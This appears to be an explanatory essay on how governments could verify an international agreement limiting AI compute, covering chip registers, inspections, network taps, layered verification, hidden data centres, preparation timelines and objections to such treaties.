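The host government would first declare its chips. It would have 120 days to move every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities and submit a register of them. The register would list the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips and the links between them, and the host would update it at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. A host might still hesitate, because the register would show a rival how much computing power the country has and where to attack it. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in concentrating the chips, because this makes them easier to watch and disable.

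Inspectors would then compare the register with what is in the building. They would see racks, serial numbers, and power and cooling equipment. The host would want to hide its screens, its customers' names and any machines doing unrelated work, such as intelligence analysis. The draft asks governments to keep AI chips apart from other computers, which would simplify the checks and give inspectors less reason to go near unrelated machines.

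The count also has to stay accurate as chips move and break. A government would give 14 days' notice of any transfer, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. At the failure rate Meta reported when training Llama 3.1 405B, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 48 hardware failures a day, so tracking any replacements would be routine work.

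The next step is to confirm any limits built into the chips. The draft lets the technical body restrict the connections between chips, the speed of their arithmetic or memory, and their numerical precision. Restricting connections and speed would help separate permitted inference from prohibited training, while restricting precision would help separate AI from other work. Inspectors would remain on site either way. If no method gave enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off.

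To check an interconnect limit, inspectors could choose pods at random, trace their cables and measure how fast data can leave. They would not need to read the data, so the host's main concern would be that the measuring equipment might copy some of it. Random sampling is very efficient when there are millions of items, but a data centre with 100,000 chips has only about 780 pods of 128. Eight linked pods of H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of eight altered pods, inspectors would need to check about 245, almost a third. They would therefore do better to look at the cables of every pod and sample only for slower tests.

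Sites also need monitoring between inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, proposes continuously monitoring a data centre's outside perimeter, the people who enter, the devices they touch, the monitoring equipment's cables and any suspicious radio or sound signals. To protect the host, the radio and sound sensors would transmit only an alarm. The draft agreement would also allow more automation and less access for foreign inspectors at military and intelligence sites, although other members might consider this unfair.

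Sooner or later a seal will break or a record will fail to match. The cause may be cheating, a repair or a software error. Cankaya points out that deterrence suffers if a host can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, and that an agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. The two sides should therefore test the system beforehand to learn what its false alarms look like. They should also agree on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends in a finding of either technical error or bad faith. Cankaya does not specify the steps, which are partly a political matter. New START had no such procedure for the dispute over converted missile tubes, which outlasted the treaty's inspections.

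The draft agreement provides challenge inspections for serious suspicions. The host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, and during that time officials from another member could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. Each inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites, though a veto would look suspicious.

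### Recording what crosses the boundary

Cameras and cable checks show what the chips could do together, but not what they are computing. Checking the computation requires examining model weights, code and customers' requests, which are the host's most valuable secrets. Cankaya's design aims to do this without revealing any of them to the verifier.

A network tap on each cable between the data centre and the outside world calculates a hash of the passing traffic. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the host stores the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the host must feed the matching data into a sealed computer system inside its own data centre. The system checks that the data produce those hashes, reruns the model's calculation to see whether it gives the recorded answer, and checks whether the rules allowed the work. If all three checks pass, the system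 outputs only a brief confirmation.

The two sides do not need a processor that both trust. Cankaya considers such a processor almost impossible to build for rival states. Researchers have demonstrated malicious changes to a chip that are very hard to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to make electronics that both sides could trust, and by Cankaya's account have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

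Each side relies on its own computers and checks the other's. The sealed system contains at least three small clusters, including one that the host trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts. No result leaves the system unless the clusters agree. Optical splitters give each side a copy of the signals, so the host can confirm that the verifier's taps send out only hashes. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, and both sides can check under a microscope that it contains no electronics.

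Storing the traffic would probably cost more than tapping it. Cankaya and four colleagues estimate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that the host of a data centre with 100,000 chips would store at most about 1,260 petabytes a year, on disks costing about €22.5 million. The chips alone would cost about $3 billion at a typical H100 price, so the disks would add less than 1 percent. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps at the boundary would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's cost. Taps on the much busier links inside would cost between 0.2 and 1.5 percent, and could probably record only random samples.

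Nobody has yet tested the complete system, and even a working version would have gaps. A tap at the boundary is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving unnoticed, but it does not prevent the work itself. It fails if there is another way out of the building, or if the host can hide data in ordinary traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* estimates that, in the worst case, tiny unpredictable variations in models' answers could conceal about 40 megabits a second at a site with 200,000 chips. At that rate, the host could smuggle out a terabyte, roughly the size of a very large model, in less than three days. Methods for repeating a model's calculations exactly could close most of this gap.

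The host takes a smaller risk. If a hash covers only a few words, a verifier with enough computing power could try likely phrases until one produced the same hash. Calculating each hash over a longer stretch of traffic would address this.

### Confirming a limit compared with checking the work

| | Confirming an interconnect limit | Checking the content of the work |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier learns | Number of chips, size of pods, cables and maximum data rate | Whether sampled work matches the host's records and obeys the rules |
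| What the host risks | Revealing the site's capacity and layout | A leak of weights, code or customers' data from the sealed system |
| Main costs | Changes to the network and slower loading of models | Taps, storage, secure computers and repeated calculations |
| What it misses | Training inside one pod and harmful uses of a permitted model | Work whose results leave by an unrecorded route |

Confirming a physical limit is better when an agreement bans only large training runs. It exposes less and involves fewer judgements, because inspectors only have to check whether, for example, a cable is too fast. But they cannot use this check to tell a model that helps design medicines from one that helps design weapons. An agreement that restricts uses needs some way to examine the work the hardware does, and software that judges a user's purpose will make mistakes.

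### Six layers of verification

Network taps are the second of six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues describe, drawing on 18 expert interviews. The first layer, security features inside the chips such as attestation, could give the clearest view of what the chips are doing. But the verifier may not trust the chips' manufacturer, and insecure chips might need replacing. The third layer uses sensors to measure things like power use and check whether the declared work accounts for all the computing that took place. Engineers could add some taps and sensors to existing data centres, though both still pose unsolved technical problems.

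The other layers depend on people: programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. They have long precedents and need relatively little preparation, but how well they would work is hard to predict. A whistleblower programme fails if everyone involved is loyal, and interviews fail if staff can lie convincingly.

Baker and colleagues propose combining the six layers because each, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and each would fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer has a 40 percent chance of detecting a violation. If the layers fail independently, the chance that at least one of the six succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95 percent. With three layers, it is about 78 percent. Real layers are not fully independent, since a small and loyal team would make both whistleblowing and interviews less effective. Baker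 and colleagues also expect that states could get around the hardware layers until much more research is done, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely heavily on the layers that depend on people, such as whistleblowing and interviews.

### Chips that nobody declared

Even a perfect limit on declared chips doesn't restrict chips in a building the inspectors don't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* leaves this problem entirely to other methods. Scher and colleagues estimate how hard it would be to find undeclared sites of different sizes. The table compares their estimates with how long each site would need for two training runs, assuming H100s at 40 percent of their top speed.

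| H100s at the site | How easy the site is to find | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time to match Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | 7 hours | 11 days |
| 10,000 | Probably possible to find | 3 days | Under 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 1 month | 3 years |
| 100 | Possibly quite difficult | 10 months | 30 years |

A hidden site with a few thousand chips is the most worrying case because it could break the draft's limit within weeks, and intelligence agencies might not notice it. As algorithms improve, smaller sites will also become dangerous. This is one reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research into more efficient training, which is much more intrusive than limiting hardware.

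A state might also hide some of its chips across several sites. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* cites a median error of 15 percent in past intelligence estimates of hidden military assets such as tanks and warheads. Chips are probably easier to account for, but the explainer still suggests it would be hard to tell whether a government had diverted 5 percent of its computing power. For a country with two million H100s, that would be 100,000 chips.

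The best remedy may be to start counting chips at the factory. Scher and colleagues propose tracking them from production until they are installed in a declared facility. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, and two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory they need. Inspectors could compare the factories' output with the registers and ask about any difference. But China is building its own supply chain, and factory monitoring would miss chips sold before it began. To find those, governments would need sales records, power data, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work.

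### How long preparation would take

Scher and colleagues think governments could locate the large data centres in days or weeks, though moving smaller groups of chips into them would take longer. They use an estimate of two to five years to develop strong security features inside chips, plus the time to produce new chips. Fitting such features to existing chips might take one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Cankaya wants a system that uses existing components and takes weeks or months to deploy, but no one has shown that this is achievable.

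Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately make the problem difficult in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report. They assume that developers can train large models across many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to regulate even those uses in detail.

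They conclude that governments could not yet verify rules on the computing done in data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. One version of their plan would install simple verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, which both sides had checked, to analyse the evidence without revealing it. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where they expect verification to remain limited even after five years.

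Their first assumption would probably make interconnect limits much less useful, and it would require inspectors to cover small data centres as well as large ones. The optimistic conclusion therefore depends mainly on checking the work, which requires hardware that does not yet exist at scale. If training across distant sites remains inefficient, governments could start sooner with simpler limits.

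### Three objections

In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which most needed inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, describes a similar danger for AI. Even narrow reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are, and better AI tools will extract more from the same data. A host that fears this will share less. The verifier is then less certain that the host is complying, opponents of the agreement in the verifier's country demand more access, and the host becomes more fearful.

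Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring so that the host can check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Cankaya's optical splitters would do part of this. Daley also wants experts from both sides to test equipment together before negotiating positions become fixed, as scientists did for two decades before the comprehensive nuclear test ban. He expects these measures to slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it. Physical limits have the further advantage, which Daley does not discuss, that repeated inspections reveal little about a laboratory's schedule, because a capped cable looks the same every day. The chip register would still reveal the laboratory's capacity.

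Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any AI arms control agreement. They argue that American law would make American companies comply while China's leaders ignored the rules at home, so an agreement would mainly slow the United States. They also consider AI impossible to verify because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a phishing attack. According to a footnote, Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the section with this second argument.

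The point about legal briefs and phishing is a good objection to rules about how people use models, but it has little force against counting chips or capping cables. The argument about compliance is harder to answer. Dodge and Hochberg note that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did not stop it, and better inspections would not have changed that. Scher and colleagues would respond to violations with sanctions and, if necessary, by disrupting the work, but they concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI. Dodge and Hochberg prefer tighter export controls, although they call the current ones leaky, citing smuggling and remote access to chips. Their approach also depends on knowing where chips are and who uses them.

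The explainer on slowing AI training concludes that current prototypes for restricting chips to inference would probably not slow training much, especially reinforcement learning. More aggressive measures, such as accounting for over 95 percent of the chips' computation or erasing their memory every few minutes, would probably gain at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. Nobody had demonstrated these measures when the author wrote the explainer, but according to a later note, developing them quickly seems feasible and prototypes of some will probably appear within months.

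The author thinks a year could be enough. Introducing the measures might also take about a year, so governments would have two years in total to develop stronger security features for the chips. But two years is the low end of Scher and colleagues' estimate for developing such features, and manufacturers would still have to produce the new chips.
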